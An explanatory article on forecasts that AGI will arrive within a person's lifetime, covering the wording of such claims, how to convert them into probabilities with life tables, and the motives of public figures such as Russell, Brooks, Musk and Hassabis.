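# Forecasts that AGI will arrive within a person's lifetime

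## What it means to say AGI will come in someone's lifetime

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, though writers differ on how capable it must be. People have been predicting when machines of roughly this kind will arrive since 1950. Some forecasts name a year, while others, called lifetime claims here, say whether AGI will come "in my lifetime", "in my children's lifetime" or "within a generation". As of late 2026, several heads of AI laboratories speak of years rather than lifetimes, and a few prominent people hold that AGI is already here. A lifetime claim therefore makes sense only if the reader knows when it was made and what the speaker meant by AGI.

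A claim that AGI will come in someone's lifetime can leave out what would have to happen first. Ford (2018) interviewed 23 prominent AI researchers and entrepreneurs for *Architects of Intelligence*, including Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's leading textbook. Ford asked when AGI might come, and Russell declined to give a number. He argued that AGI still needed conceptual breakthroughs, which bigger datasets or faster machines do not deliver on a schedule. He gave the example of the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in September 1933 voiced the consensus that nobody would ever extract energy from atoms. Leo Szilard read the speech the next morning, was annoyed by it, and came up with the nuclear chain reaction, by Russell's count about 16 hours after Rutherford spoke.

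Ford then asked whether Russell expected AGI in his lifetime. Russell replied that, when pressed, he will sometimes say he expects it "in my children's lifetime". He added that he was hedging a bit, because life extension technology might lengthen that lifetime considerably.

Ford asked whether AGI would arrive in Russell's lifetime, and Russell said he expected it in his children's. The reader doesn't learn the children's ages, and medicine may lengthen their lives. Russell's answer also doesn't define AGI or give a probability, and "I expect" could mean a 55 per cent chance or a 95 per cent one. Any lifetime claim may fail to specify whose life it refers to, what counts as AGI or how probable it is that AGI will arrive in that time.

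Russell's reasons were that researchers could already describe the missing breakthroughs and that more talent and money were going into the field than ever before. He estimated that AGI would take about a dozen more conceptual advances like those of the previous 60 years, and thought it was probably not hundreds of years away. He considered a numerical forecast futile, but the lifetime phrase let him give a rough timescale.

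### The vocabulary of forecasts

A timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive, given as one year, a range of years, or a list of probabilities for different dates. In August 2021, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published probabilities for "transformative AI", a concept related to AGI that people usually define by its effect on the world. He put the chance of its arrival at more than 10 per cent by 2036, about 50 per cent by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. *Timeline of AI timelines*, an online chronology of such forecasts, reproduces his estimates.

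Each of those figures is the probability that the event will have happened by a given date, so it can only stay level or rise for later dates. Subtracting one figure from another gives the probability for the period between their dates. On Karnofsky's numbers, the probability of arrival between 2060 and 2100 is about one-sixth, and the probability of arrival after 2100 or never is about one-third.

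The median date is the year by which a forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Karnofsky's is about 2060. Half of his probability lies beyond that year, and he also gave the event a real chance of happening by 2036, so his median is not a prediction that it will happen in 2060 itself.

An aggregated forecast combines many people's answers into one. Ford produced one by asking his interviewees for their median dates, meaning the year by which they thought human-level AI had a 50 percent probability. Most would answer only anonymously, but the inventor Ray Kurzweil gave 2029 on the record and the roboticist Rodney Brooks gave 2200. The average was 2099, according to Luckbox's *When Will Science Achieve AI*, although a number of participants thought AGI possible within 20 years.

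An average of this kind is sensitive to the most distant answers. Suppose five people say 2030, 2035, 2045, 2070 and 2200. Their average is 2076, and their median, the middle answer, is 2045. If the last person switches from 2200 to 2500, the average rises to 2136 and the median stays at 2045.

To resolve a forecast is to judge it right or wrong by a rule fixed in advance. "It will rain in Paris tomorrow" is easy to resolve once everyone agrees on a weather station, but a forecast of AGI is harder. When Elon Musk forecast in a 2022 tweet that AGI would arrive by 2029, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus challenged him to a $100,000 bet. Such a bet can't be settled until both sides agree on what would count as AGI. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed one possible rule, under which success at eight or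 more of ten very different tasks would count as strong evidence of generality.

### What each form commits the speaker to

The common wordings differ mainly in where they put the deadline.

| Wording | Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| "In my lifetime" | The speaker's death | AGI arrives while the speaker is alive. The older the speaker, the bolder the claim. |
| "In my children's lifetime" | The death of the last surviving child | AGI arrives within a span that may exceed 80 years if the children are small. The speaker need not live to see it. |
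| "Within a generation" | No agreed date; 30 years is one reading | AGI arrives within a few decades, whoever is alive by then. |
| "This century" | The end of 2100 | AGI arrives by a date that is the same for every speaker. The claim gets bolder as the century runs out. |
| "Not in my lifetime" | The speaker's death | AGI does not arrive before then. Nothing follows about the years after. |

If children outlive their parents, anyone who expects AGI "in my lifetime" must also expect it "in my children's lifetime". Russell made the second claim, which is weaker and therefore safer. A person can also hold it alongside "not in my lifetime", by expecting AGI to arrive after their own death but before their children's.

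What the forecast means also depends on the speaker's age. If a woman of 30 and a man of 80 both say "not in my lifetime" today, she is ruling out AGI for perhaps half a century and he for perhaps a decade. Both could turn out to be right even if they disagree about the technology.

A forecast that AGI will arrive "in my lifetime" can come true on any day the speaker is alive, but it fails only if the speaker dies before AGI arrives, and by then they can't answer for it. A forecast of "not in my lifetime" can be proved wrong while the speaker is alive, but it is proved right only if they die first.

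A forecast tied to a child's life has a firm deadline if it refers to an event with a known date, such as a birthday, but not if it refers only to the child's lifetime. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website that collects dated forecasts, includes one from 2015 by Chris Urmson, who then led Google's self-driving car programme. His eldest son was 11 and would turn 16 in four and a half years, and Urmson's team was committed to making sure that the boy would not need a driving licence. The service Urmson had in mind was not available when 2020 came.

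The loosest wording is "our lifetimes". Lifeboat Foundation's *This is when AI's top researchers think artificial general intelligence will be*, a note on Ford's survey written at the time, summarized the result as "maybe within our lifetimes, but don't hold out". The average answer was 81 years away, in 2099. A baby born in 2018 would be 81 by then and a reader who was 40 in 2018 would be 121, so whether the summary was fair depends on the reader's age.

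### Turing, Good and Minsky

Both vague and fairly precise deadlines date back to the beginning of the field. *Timeline of AI timelines* paraphrases the mathematician Alan Turing's 1950 paper as predicting that by 2000 computers could answer questions in a way people could not tell from human answers. That forecast has a date and something close to a test. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, published in September 2026, Brockman said that the word "intelligent" has no good definition, so Turing replaced it with an observable result, whether a person can tell the machine from a human being.

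People may stop caring about a test for AGI once machines pass it. Brockman's interviewer, for example, took it as obvious that AI had long ago learned to talk like a human, and said that for him AGI had more to do with learning continuously.

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked on wartime codebreaking at Bletchley Park, wrote in 1965 that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an "ultraintelligent machine" within the twentieth century. The forecast, as quoted in The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions, is unusually complete because it gives a probability (above one half), a deadline that does not depend on how long anyone lives, and a bar well above ordinary human ability. In the same year Herbert Simon, another founder of AI, predicted without hedging that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. His forecast also sets a deadline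 and a high bar.

Marvin Minsky's 1967 prediction is the closest of these to a modern lifetime claim. In the archive's version, he predicted that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation." The archive's deadline is 1997, based on a generation of 30 years, but a generation of 20 years would make it 1987. "Substantially" is also vague, so someone defending the prediction could dispute how much of the problem had to be solved.

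The archive lists all of these forecasts as falsified, which is less fair to Good than to the others because he claimed only that the machine was more likely than not to exist by 2000. It did not exist by then, but an event given a 60 per cent chance should still fail to happen four times in ten, so one miss does not show that the estimate was wrong.

In 1993 Vernor Vinge, the novelist and mathematician who popularised the idea of a technological singularity, wrote that within thirty years "we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence". The archive counts this forecast as wrong because no superhuman intelligence existed in 2023. Read strictly, though, Vinge predicted only that we would have the means to create one, not that we would have done so. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the philosopher Toby Ord lists 14 common errors, including treating what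 could happen as what will happen.

### How the definition can decide the answer

Another of Ord's errors is to use the same words to forecast very different things. On 3 September 2026, for example, OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, and Brockman told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". In the same briefing, he granted that AGI remains a "gray, fuzzy thing", and when someone asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes the briefing from a report in The New Stack. Asked directly whether OpenAI had reached AGI, Brockman answered that for him personally it had, according to ynet's Hebrew-language report *OpenAI חשפה את GPT-6 וטוענת*.

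Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has said without qualification that AGI is already here. His post on X, which appears in The Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI*, consists of a count of the Nvidia processors behind Astra, the sentence "AGI has arrived", congratulations, and a mention of 400,000 more processors to come. It was his second such announcement of the year. He based the first on the popularity of AI agents, as TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* points out, so his grounds for the claim had changed between the two.

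AGI Society observed a week later that neither man had named a definition, a test or a threshold, and added that no generally accepted test exists. OpenAI's Charter does define AGI, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* sets that definition beside Astra's results: 59.3 per cent on a benchmark of realistic office tasks and 41.4 per cent on one that checks whether a model can automate a multi-step workflow. Benchmarks are a poor measure of performance across the economy, so these scores do not prove that Astra falls short of the Charter's definition, but they make it hard to claim that Astra plainly meets it. OpenAI's launch materials make no formal claim of AGI.

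Even if people agreed on a test for AGI, they would need to specify how it is run. ARC-AGI-3 places a system in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. Astra scored 99.9 per cent in a setup that let it keep its own reasoning from one move to the next, and 62.7 per cent in the standard setup, which removes that memory. Whether a bet on "90 per cent on ARC-AGI-3" paid out would have depended on the setup, which few bettors would have thought to specify. ARC Prize, which runs the test, cautions that even a near-perfect score is not proof of AGI.

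Russell defined AGI differently in 2018. Earlier in the interview, in Ford's chapter *Stuart J. Russell*, he described it as general-purpose intelligence much like our own, which could learn to operate in pretty much any circumstance. His examples were designing a high-speed boat, working out what is wrong with a dog and laying the table for dinner. Laying the table needs a body, which the Charter's definition does not obviously require. He also doubted that AGI would arrive at a single moment, since he expected machines to surpass people in one ability after another. Brockman has come to a similar view. He told Stratechery that OpenAI's founders had imagined a moment that everyone would recognise, but "it hasn't played out like that at all".

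Two months before Astra, Ord told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that AGI could easily be more than a decade away. He and Huang may differ partly because of what happened in those two months, and partly because they disagree about what the machines can do. But they may also mean different things by AGI, and without their definitions nobody can work out how much of the gap that explains. Russell's claim also depends on the definition. If we accept Huang's post, AGI arrived about eight years after Russell spoke, within his children's lifetime, but if AGI has to cope with almost any circumstance, the claim is still open.

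## Turning a lifetime into dates and probabilities

People of different ages set different deadlines when they say AGI will arrive "in my lifetime", even if they agree on a definition of AGI. *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026), the official American tables of survival by age, gives a 20-year-old an average of 59.7 more years, a 45-year-old 36.5 and a 70-year-old 16. If all three say today that AGI will arrive in their lifetime, their deadlines fall around 2086, 2063 and 2042.

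Those years are only averages. Many 70-year-olds will die before 2042 and many will live well past it, so the probability that a lifetime claim is true depends on two uncertain dates, when AGI arrives and when the speaker dies.

### The formula

To find a person's chance of living to see AGI, take each future year in turn, multiply the chance that AGI arrives in that year by the chance that the person is still alive then, and add up the results:

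chance of living to see AGI = sum over all years t of a(t) × s(t)

Here a(t) is the chance that AGI first arrives in year t. It equals the timeline's cumulative probability for year t minus that for the year before. These chances add up to less than 100 per cent if the forecaster thinks AGI may never come. s(t) is the chance that a person alive today is still alive in year t. The products can be added because AGI can first arrive in only one year.

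A life table supplies s(t). Arias and colleagues start with 100,000 imaginary newborns and work out how many would reach each age if the death rates of 2024 applied throughout their lives. Of these, 95,262 would reach 45 and 88,595 would reach 60. Dividing the second number by the first gives a 45-year-old a 93 per cent chance of reaching 60.

### A worked example

For a(t) we can use the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey of AI experts and skilled forecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert in spring 2026 gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The survey defined AGI strictly, as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per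 cent of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

The experts also estimated when AGI would arrive if it arrives before 2100. They gave a 25 per cent chance that it comes by 2039, 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065. Because they put the chance of AGI arriving before 2100 at 80 per cent, each figure has to be multiplied by 0.8 to get the overall probability. That gives a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065. The overall probability reaches 50 per cent in about 2057, not 2050.

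The survey doesn't specify how the probability is distributed between those dates, so the simplest assumption is an even spread. The 20 points between 2039 and 2050 come to about 1.8 per cent a year. For a person who is 45 in 2026, the entry for 2041 is 1.8 per cent times the 93 per cent chance of reaching 60, or about 1.7 per cent. Doing the same for every year and adding the results gives the totals in the bottom row of the table below. The other rows show the average chance of being alive during each period.

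| Period | Chance that AGI arrives in it | Alive, if 20 in 2026 | Alive, if 45 in 2026 | Alive, if 70 in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 to 2039 | 20% | 99% | 98% | 84% |
| 2039 to 2050 | 20% | 98% | 89% | 40% |
| 2050 to 2065 | 20% | 94% | 69% | 4% |
| 2065 to 2100 | 20% | 61% | 10% | 0% |
| **Chance of living to see AGI** | | **70%** | **53%** | **26%** |

Under these forecasts, AGI will probably arrive within the lifetime of a 20-year-old but probably not within that of a 70-year-old. The chance falls below one half for people in their late forties. Sex matters much less than age. At 70, the chance is about 24 per cent for a man and 27 per cent for a woman.

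A quicker method is to add a person's life expectancy to the current year and look up the probability of AGI by then. That gives about 72, 57 and 25 per cent for the three ages, close to the full calculation. The results are too high for the two younger people because the forecast puts less probability on each year after 2065 than on each year before. Dying ten years earlier than average therefore lowers a 45-year-old's chance of seeing AGI by more than living ten years longer would raise it.

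The shortcut works here only because the forecast is spread over many decades. If AGI were instead certain to arrive in 2045, a person who is 70 today would be 89. The shortcut would put their chance of seeing it at zero, because 89 is beyond their life expectancy. But the Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*, based on 2023 death rates, implies that 31 per cent of 70-year-old men and 42 per cent of 70-year-old women live to 89.

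### How far to trust the figures

The results look more exact than they are, partly because they combine medians from separate questions. The expert who gives the median answer on whether AGI will come before 2100 may not give the median answer on when. Suppose three experts put the chance of AGI this century at 60, 80 and 90 per cent, and the chance that it comes by 2050, if it comes this century, at 80, 30 and 50 per cent. The medians are 80 and 50 per cent, which multiply to 40 per cent. But the three experts' own chances of AGI by 2050 are 48, 24 and 45 per cent, with a median of 45. Calculating each expert's chance first and then taking the median would be better, but that requires everyone's individual answers.

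The even spread is also a guess, and it matters most for young people, whose old age falls in the long period from 2065 to 2100. The 20-year-old's total would rise from 70 to 76 per cent if all the probability in that period fell at the beginning, and drop to 61 per cent if it all fell at the end. The 20 per cent chance that AGI comes after 2100 or never makes little difference to the three people in the table, because even the youngest would be 94 in 2100.

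The LEAP question is about what the panel will agree on, so if the panel takes several years to recognise AGI, a person could live to see the technology but die before the experts agree that it has arrived. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, gave the same 80 per cent chance but a slightly earlier median of 2047. If the rest of their forecast is also earlier, all three people would have a somewhat better chance under their figures.

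### When lives get longer

Arias and colleagues use a period life table, which applies the death rates of one year to an entire life. But a person who is 20 now will turn 80 in about 2086 and face that year's death rate for 80-year-olds, not the 2024 rate. A cohort life table covers people born in the same year and uses the death rates of each year they live through. For people who are still alive, it has to rely on projections. The Social Security Administration's *Cohort Life Tables* contain such projections up to 2100.

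If the death rate at every age fell by 1 per cent a year from now on, the chance of living to see AGI would rise from 70 to 73 per cent for the 20-year-old, from 53 to 56 per cent for the 45-year-old and from 26 to 27 per cent for the 70-year-old. The effect is small because most people aged 20 or 45 would survive the next few decades anyway, and people aged 70 have little time to benefit from gradual improvements.

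Differences between people can matter more than the choice of life table. In the 2024 figures, 59 per cent of Americans live to 80, compared with 77 per cent of Asian Americans and 41 per cent of American Indians and Alaska Natives. The national average also may not apply to a public figure with good doctors or a serious illness.

When Stuart Russell told Ford that life extension might stretch his deadline, he was thinking of something more dramatic than gradual improvement. In the extreme case, nobody now alive dies before 2100, and all three people in the example have the same 80 per cent chance of seeing AGI this century. The 20-year-old's chance rises by 10 percentage points and the 70-year-old's by 54. But the 70-year-old also needs a life-extension treatment soonest, and one that arrives in 2060 will come too late for nearly everyone of that age.

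Life extension makes a lifetime claim less informative. For a child born in 2015, "in my child's lifetime" means by 2100 if the child lives to 85, and by 2165 if the child lives to 150. The claim is more likely to be true with the longer lifespan, but only because AGI has 65 more years to arrive. If there were no limit on human life, the claim would mean only that AGI will arrive eventually.

### When AGI changes how long people live

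The formula counts only whether a person is alive when AGI arrives, so the result doesn't depend on whether AGI later cures diseases or kills people. Someone counts as having seen AGI whether it then adds 50 years to their life or kills them a week later. These effects would matter a great deal in estimating how many years a person will live with AGI.

The AI systems that precede AGI might speed up medical research, and they would probably do so most in the cases where AGI comes early. If they do, s(t) has to be the chance of being alive in year t given that AGI arrives in that year, which an ordinary life table doesn't provide.

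Ignoring the link between AGI's arrival date and medical progress can make a person's chance of seeing AGI look too low. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive in 2045 or 2075. If it's coming in 2045, better medicine gives a person who is 70 today a 60 per cent chance of living that long. If it isn't coming until 2075, medicine improves slowly, and they have a 38 per cent chance of living to 2045 and no chance of living to 2075. Their chance of seeing AGI is half of 60 per cent, or 30 per cent. Someone who ignores the link would average the two survival rates for 2045, get 49 per cent, and halve that to about 25 per cent.

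Rapid progress in AI could also lead to deadly accidents or attacks before anyone builds AGI, which would make people less likely to survive in the cases where AGI comes soon. We can't tell from a life table whether this effect is larger than the opposite effect.

### A generation and a child's lifetime

"Within a generation" is harder to convert because "generation" can mean two very different lengths of time. If it means 25 years, the usual gap between parents and children, the deadline is 2051 and the LEAP figures give a chance of about 41 per cent. But demographers also use "generation" for everyone born in a particular year, and Arias and colleagues use "generation life table" as another name for a cohort life table, which ends only when the last member has died. At present death rates, about 2 per cent of newborns reach 100, so the generation born in 2026 will still have members in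 2126. The chance of AGI within that generation's lifetime is at least 80 per cent, but the LEAP figures can't give a more exact number because the experts were not asked about the years after 2100.

If the LEAP figures are right, a particular child born in 2026 has about a 77 per cent chance of living to see AGI before 2100, and perhaps a little more if later arrival also counts. "In my children's lifetime" is therefore a fairly safe claim for a new parent, and safer for a parent of several children if only one of them has to be alive.

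Russell repeated his claim to the journalist Danny Fortson for a profile in *The Times* of London, around the time of his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Fortson reported that Russell expected superintelligent machines "in my kid's lifetime", and added, "In other words, the next 70 or 80 years." From 2019, that means by 2089 or 2099.

The number is reasonable for a young child. In the American tables a newborn has an average of 79 years left and a 10-year-old has 69.5. But Russell was 57, and Fortson did not give the child's age. For a 20-year-old the same method would have given 60 years. Even a very young child could live longer than the average. About 59 per cent of newborns live past 80 and 26 per cent past 90, so Russell's claim could easily cover a longer period than the newspaper's figure. Fortson also left out the possibility of life extension.

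Russell gave only a latest date, but a reader might think he expected the machines to take 70 or 80 years. A person who is sure that AGI will arrive in 2035 can truthfully say that it will come in their children's lifetime, and so can a person who expects it in 2090. Fortson did warn that Russell admits he is probably wrong. That admission makes more sense as a comment on any particular date than on the original claim, since nobody can expect something to happen and also think that it probably won't.

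### Rodney Brooks puts a date on his lifetime

Rodney Brooks, who gave Ford the year 2200 for AGI, avoided these problems by choosing a cutoff date himself. On 1 January 2018 he published a long list of predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel (Brooks 2018). He looked 32 years ahead because he would then be 95 and, he suspected, too exhausted to keep arguing about whether he had been right. He marked some predictions "NIML", for "not in my lifetime". In his first annual review, he defined NIML as not until after 31 December 2049 (Brooks 2019).

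Brooks's definition makes his claims bolder than the ordinary phrase would. He is now 71, and according to the Social Security Administration's figures a man of that age has about a 9 per cent chance of reaching 95 and an average of 14 more years to live. If he had said "not in my lifetime" about AGI as LEAP defines it, he would have about a 22 per cent chance of being wrong under the literal meaning and a 40 per cent chance under his own definition, because AGI that arrived after his death but before 2050 would still count against him. His definition also lets other people check the claim in 2050 without knowing when he died.

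Six of the original predictions carried the label, and only one was about machine intelligence. Brooks predicted that nobody would build by then "a robot that has any real idea about its own existence", or one that understands the existence of humans as a six-year-old does. The other five were about flying cars, underground car transport, cars that face the "trolley problem" of choosing whom to harm in an accident, rocket travel between cities, and the hyperloop, a proposed system of passenger capsules in low-pressure tubes. He thought an AI system with a continuous existence at the level of a mouse could not arrive before 2030, and a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog could not arrive before 2048.

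Brooks has not yet graded his prediction about a robot's idea of itself. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) wrote that his predictions had held up pretty well but had been a little too optimistic overall, and he left this entry without a comment. That summer, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), he counted 19 predictions still open, five of them marked "not in my lifetime", including the one about AI.

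The sixth was the hyperloop, which Brooks had already scored in his own favour, 26 years early, because no company was still working on it. His judgement may well be sensible, but it's another forecast, since someone could still revive the idea before 2050.

The AI entry will be harder to score because people can disagree about what counts as a "real idea" of one's own existence. A robot might talk fluently about itself without convincing Brooks that it understands anything. He expected such arguments from the start, predicting that people would claim things had already happened when he thought they had not. He now grades achievements as "hemming and hawing" if they look like what he described but work differently from what everyone had expected. The entry also has different criteria from the LEAP question. A system that did office work better than nearly all professionals could count as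 AGI for the panel without being a robot, and it would not contradict Brooks's prediction.

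## Why public figures answer in lifetimes

Brooks took the trouble to turn his own lifetime into a date, which most people who talk about AGI in lifetimes never do. They could have several reasons for using lifetimes. Interviewers may ask the question that way. Speakers may think that nobody can justify a date, or may prefer a deadline too distant to embarrass them. Talking about lifetimes is also a way to tell listeners that the subject affects their own lives. Money and politics can affect how near or far a speaker places AGI, whatever unit they use, and some speakers may hope to live to see it.

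### What the interviewer asks

Ford asked Russell about AGI in Russell's own lifetime, and he also asked all 23 interviewees for their median dates. In his book's survey chapter, excerpted on the website of his publisher, Packt, Ford calls this poll "very informal". Five people declined to guess. The other 18 each named a year, and all but Kurzweil and Brooks did so anonymously. The three earliest guesses were 2029, 2036 and 2038, and the average was 2099.

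Most of these experts would give a year if asked, even though many of them told Ford that the path to AGI was highly uncertain. The World Economic Forum's *This is when experts think we'll develop AI as smart as humans* (2018) describes the same thing happening at a conference that year. On the last day, participants suggested dates, mostly for fun. Marek Rosa, an AI entrepreneur, said he had no idea which year AGI would arrive, but would say ten years from then if he had to pick. According to the article, some of the answers were jokes and others were total guesses.

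An answer in lifetimes may therefore reflect the question more than the speaker's views, and speakers may not put much trust in an answer that someone had to press them for. But the question can't fully explain Russell's answer, because Ford asked about Russell's lifetime and Russell changed it to his children's. Russell also said he sometimes gives this answer "when pressed", which suggests he already had it ready.

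### Russell's case against dates

Russell thought AGI still needed breakthroughs, such as machines understanding language well enough to learn chemistry from a textbook and then solve exam problems for the right reasons. Another was planning over long periods, which people do by breaking a large goal into smaller steps. He didn't expect more data or computing power to produce these advances, so he had no trend to extend. His story about Rutherford, who ruled out atomic energy less than a day before Szilard thought of the chain reaction, supports the claim that even a leading expert can't tell how close a breakthrough is.

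On its own, the Rutherford story is only a reason to give no forecast. Rutherford was far too pessimistic, but Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky were far too optimistic about AI in the 1960s. Someone who knew only these cases would have no reason to prefer 80 years to 8 or 800. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, takes a similar view in an article in The Next Web (2023), where he says he doesn't think it plausible that anyone could know "how many years, how many decades" human-level AI will take.

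To get from the story to "in my children's lifetime", Russell also needs his premise that AGI requires about a dozen more advances like those of the previous 60 years. He did no calculation, but a simple one shows how the argument could work. Suppose AI produced a dozen such advances in those 60 years, an average of one every five years, and new ones keep arriving at random at the same rate. The next could come tomorrow or in 15 years. The time needed for all twelve is easier to predict, because long and short waits partly cancel out. The chance of getting all twelve within 80 years is about 87 per cent. Someone who can't predict when any single breakthrough will come may therefore still have good grounds for saying that AGI will arrive in their children's lifetime.

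The weak point in Russell's claim is the number of advances. If AGI needs 24 of them, the chance of getting there within 80 years at the same rate drops to about 4 per cent. Many of Ford's interviewees said that the number of remaining hurdles was unknown. Russell expected the extra talent and money in the field to speed up progress, which would make his claim more likely to hold, but he had no way to check his count of the advances needed.

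Some people who think AGI needs further breakthroughs give dates anyway. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind and led it until August 2026, has a list of missing pieces similar to Russell's. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*, it includes long-term planning, better memory, greater consistency and the ability to keep learning. He nevertheless saw a "very good chance" of AGI within five years. He said bigger models were still improving, though somewhat less than at first, which gave him a trend to go by.

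If a speaker forecasts AGI within a lifetime because they distrust specific dates, the claim is probably sincere, but it covers a very wide range of years. Readers would be wrong to look for a more specific date behind it.

### Deadlines that nobody can check

Brooks later wrote that his answer of 2200 may have skewed Ford's average "a little". It did raise the average, since the other 17 guesses average about 2093. Brooks added that he wished he had said 2300, which would have moved the average to about 2105. He had since been using that year in his talks, and nobody who heard them will live long enough to check the forecast.

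Fear of embarrassment probably doesn't explain his answer, since he publishes dated predictions on other subjects and grades them every year. The 16 people who would not let Ford print their names are better evidence that experts worry about getting a date wrong in public. Kurzweil evidently didn't mind the risk, since he put his name to the earliest date.

Missing a near deadline may not hurt a forecaster much either. In 2022 Elon Musk predicted AGI by 2029. In May 2024 a Google product manager asked how long AGI would take, and he replied "Next year". A few weeks before the end of 2025, he told staff at his company xAI that the company could reach AGI within the next couple of years, perhaps in 2026. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026* (2025) mocked him for the change, but he also told the staff that xAI was raising about $20 billion to $30 billion a year.

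In another statement from 2024, quoted by the Indian broadcaster NDTV, Musk defined AGI as smarter than the smartest human and said it would probably come the next year or within two years. His other forecast, "Next year", failed when 2025 ended, but this one extended into 2026. On 22 November 2026 he announced that superintelligence had arrived, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026), but he didn't say which model he meant. The computer scientist Yann LeCun replied that we still don't have cars that can drive themselves in all conditions.

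A forecast for 2300 can be reasonable, but no one alive today can use it to judge the forecaster's accuracy. Musk's forecasts are for dates soon enough to check, and the one for 2025 counts against him.

### Making the subject personal

A speaker who wants an audience to take AGI seriously might prefer to talk about lifetimes rather than dates, because many people care about what will happen to their children but few plan for 2099.

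Most of the evidence for this motive comes from journalists. In the summary of Ford's poll that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, an editor described an average answer of 2099 as "maybe within our lifetimes". Axios' *A look at the surprisingly quarrelsome field of artificial intelligence* (2018) covered the same book but gave the range of answers, from 11 to 182 years. The editor's wording suggests that AGI might concern readers personally, but the range is more useful for judging the forecast because it shows how widely the experts disagreed.

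It's harder to show that experts choose the phrase for its effect. Russell said he used it to hedge. Even if some speakers want to make the subject personal, that is no reason to think their forecasts are worse than other people's. Listeners will still have to work out the dates for themselves.

### Money on both sides

Commercial interest is a poor explanation for lifetime claims, because a founder who expects AGI "in my children's lifetime" gives investors little reason to hurry. It may, however, help explain why heads of AI companies now give forecasts in years. In spring 2026, Greg Brockman of OpenAI said AGI was "70 to 80%" there and would arrive within the next couple of years, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*.

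Investors are funding this prospect. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that the company Recursive Superintelligence has raised hundreds of millions of dollars to build AI that improves itself. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, was leaving to start a company that aims to automate AI research, with money from two venture capital firms and computing power from Google.

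People inside the industry see the problem too. At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said that nobody should turn AGI into a marketing term or use it for commercial gain. Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who challenged Musk to a bet, quotes the remark approvingly in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (2026). Marcus thinks that AGI will not arrive this decade and that society has made a trillion-dollar bet that it is close.

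Critics can also gain from their forecasts. In his post, Marcus says AGI is not even close and then asks readers to subscribe if they want more of his "sharp analysis". He has far less money at stake than Musk, but part of his audience comes to him for scepticism and might leave if he changed his mind.

If commercial interest badly distorted forecasts, company leaders should have a much worse record than people with nothing to sell. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most and that AI experts had also underestimated it. Company leaders were mostly slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

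Todd's comparison covers short-term progress, so it doesn't show whether anyone is right about AGI. Delays of up to three times the forecast length also matter more over longer periods, since a two-year forecast would become a range of two to six years. Todd also has a stake in the result, because he published an article in March 2025 arguing that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. Even so, his results make it hard to dismiss a forecast just because the forecaster runs an AI company.

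### Moving governments

Some people want governments to prepare for AGI, and a near date makes that more urgent. Hassabis has come close to saying so. In May 2026 he ended Google's developer conference by saying that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity", the singularity being a point at which AI surpasses human intelligence. He then told an interviewer for Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) that he had used "a little bit provocative" terms partly because he wanted governments, economists and the public to take the subject more seriously.

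His admission was about his language, and he didn't say that he had changed his date for effect. He told Semafor that his team had debated the line "back and forth" and that he wanted to be authentic about what he was thinking. Both explanations can be true, because people often choose strong words for things they believe. NDTV reported that his chief executive, Sundar Pichai, also said that AGI was coming sooner rather than later and that it was "important to communicate that".

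Hassabis has given enough dates for AGI to check whether they follow his politics. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) lists his answers from December 2025, May 2026 and October 2026, each giving a nearer date than the one before. The October answer comes from a *Wall Street Journal* magazine profile, which Mint republished as *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. In it he says, "I'm updating nearer and nearer".

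The trend looks different if we include the answers he gave earlier in 2025 in Kantrowitz (2025), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*, and Axios' *Google leaders see AGI arriving around 2030* (2025).

| When he spoke | His answer | Years implied | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Three to five years | 2028 to 2030 | Kantrowitz |
| May 2025 | Around 2030 | About 2030 | Axios |
| December 2025 | Five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 | Tom's Guide |
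| January 2026 | Five to ten years | 2031 to 2036 | Marcus |
| April 2026 | "Very good chance" within five years | By 2031 | The Decoder |
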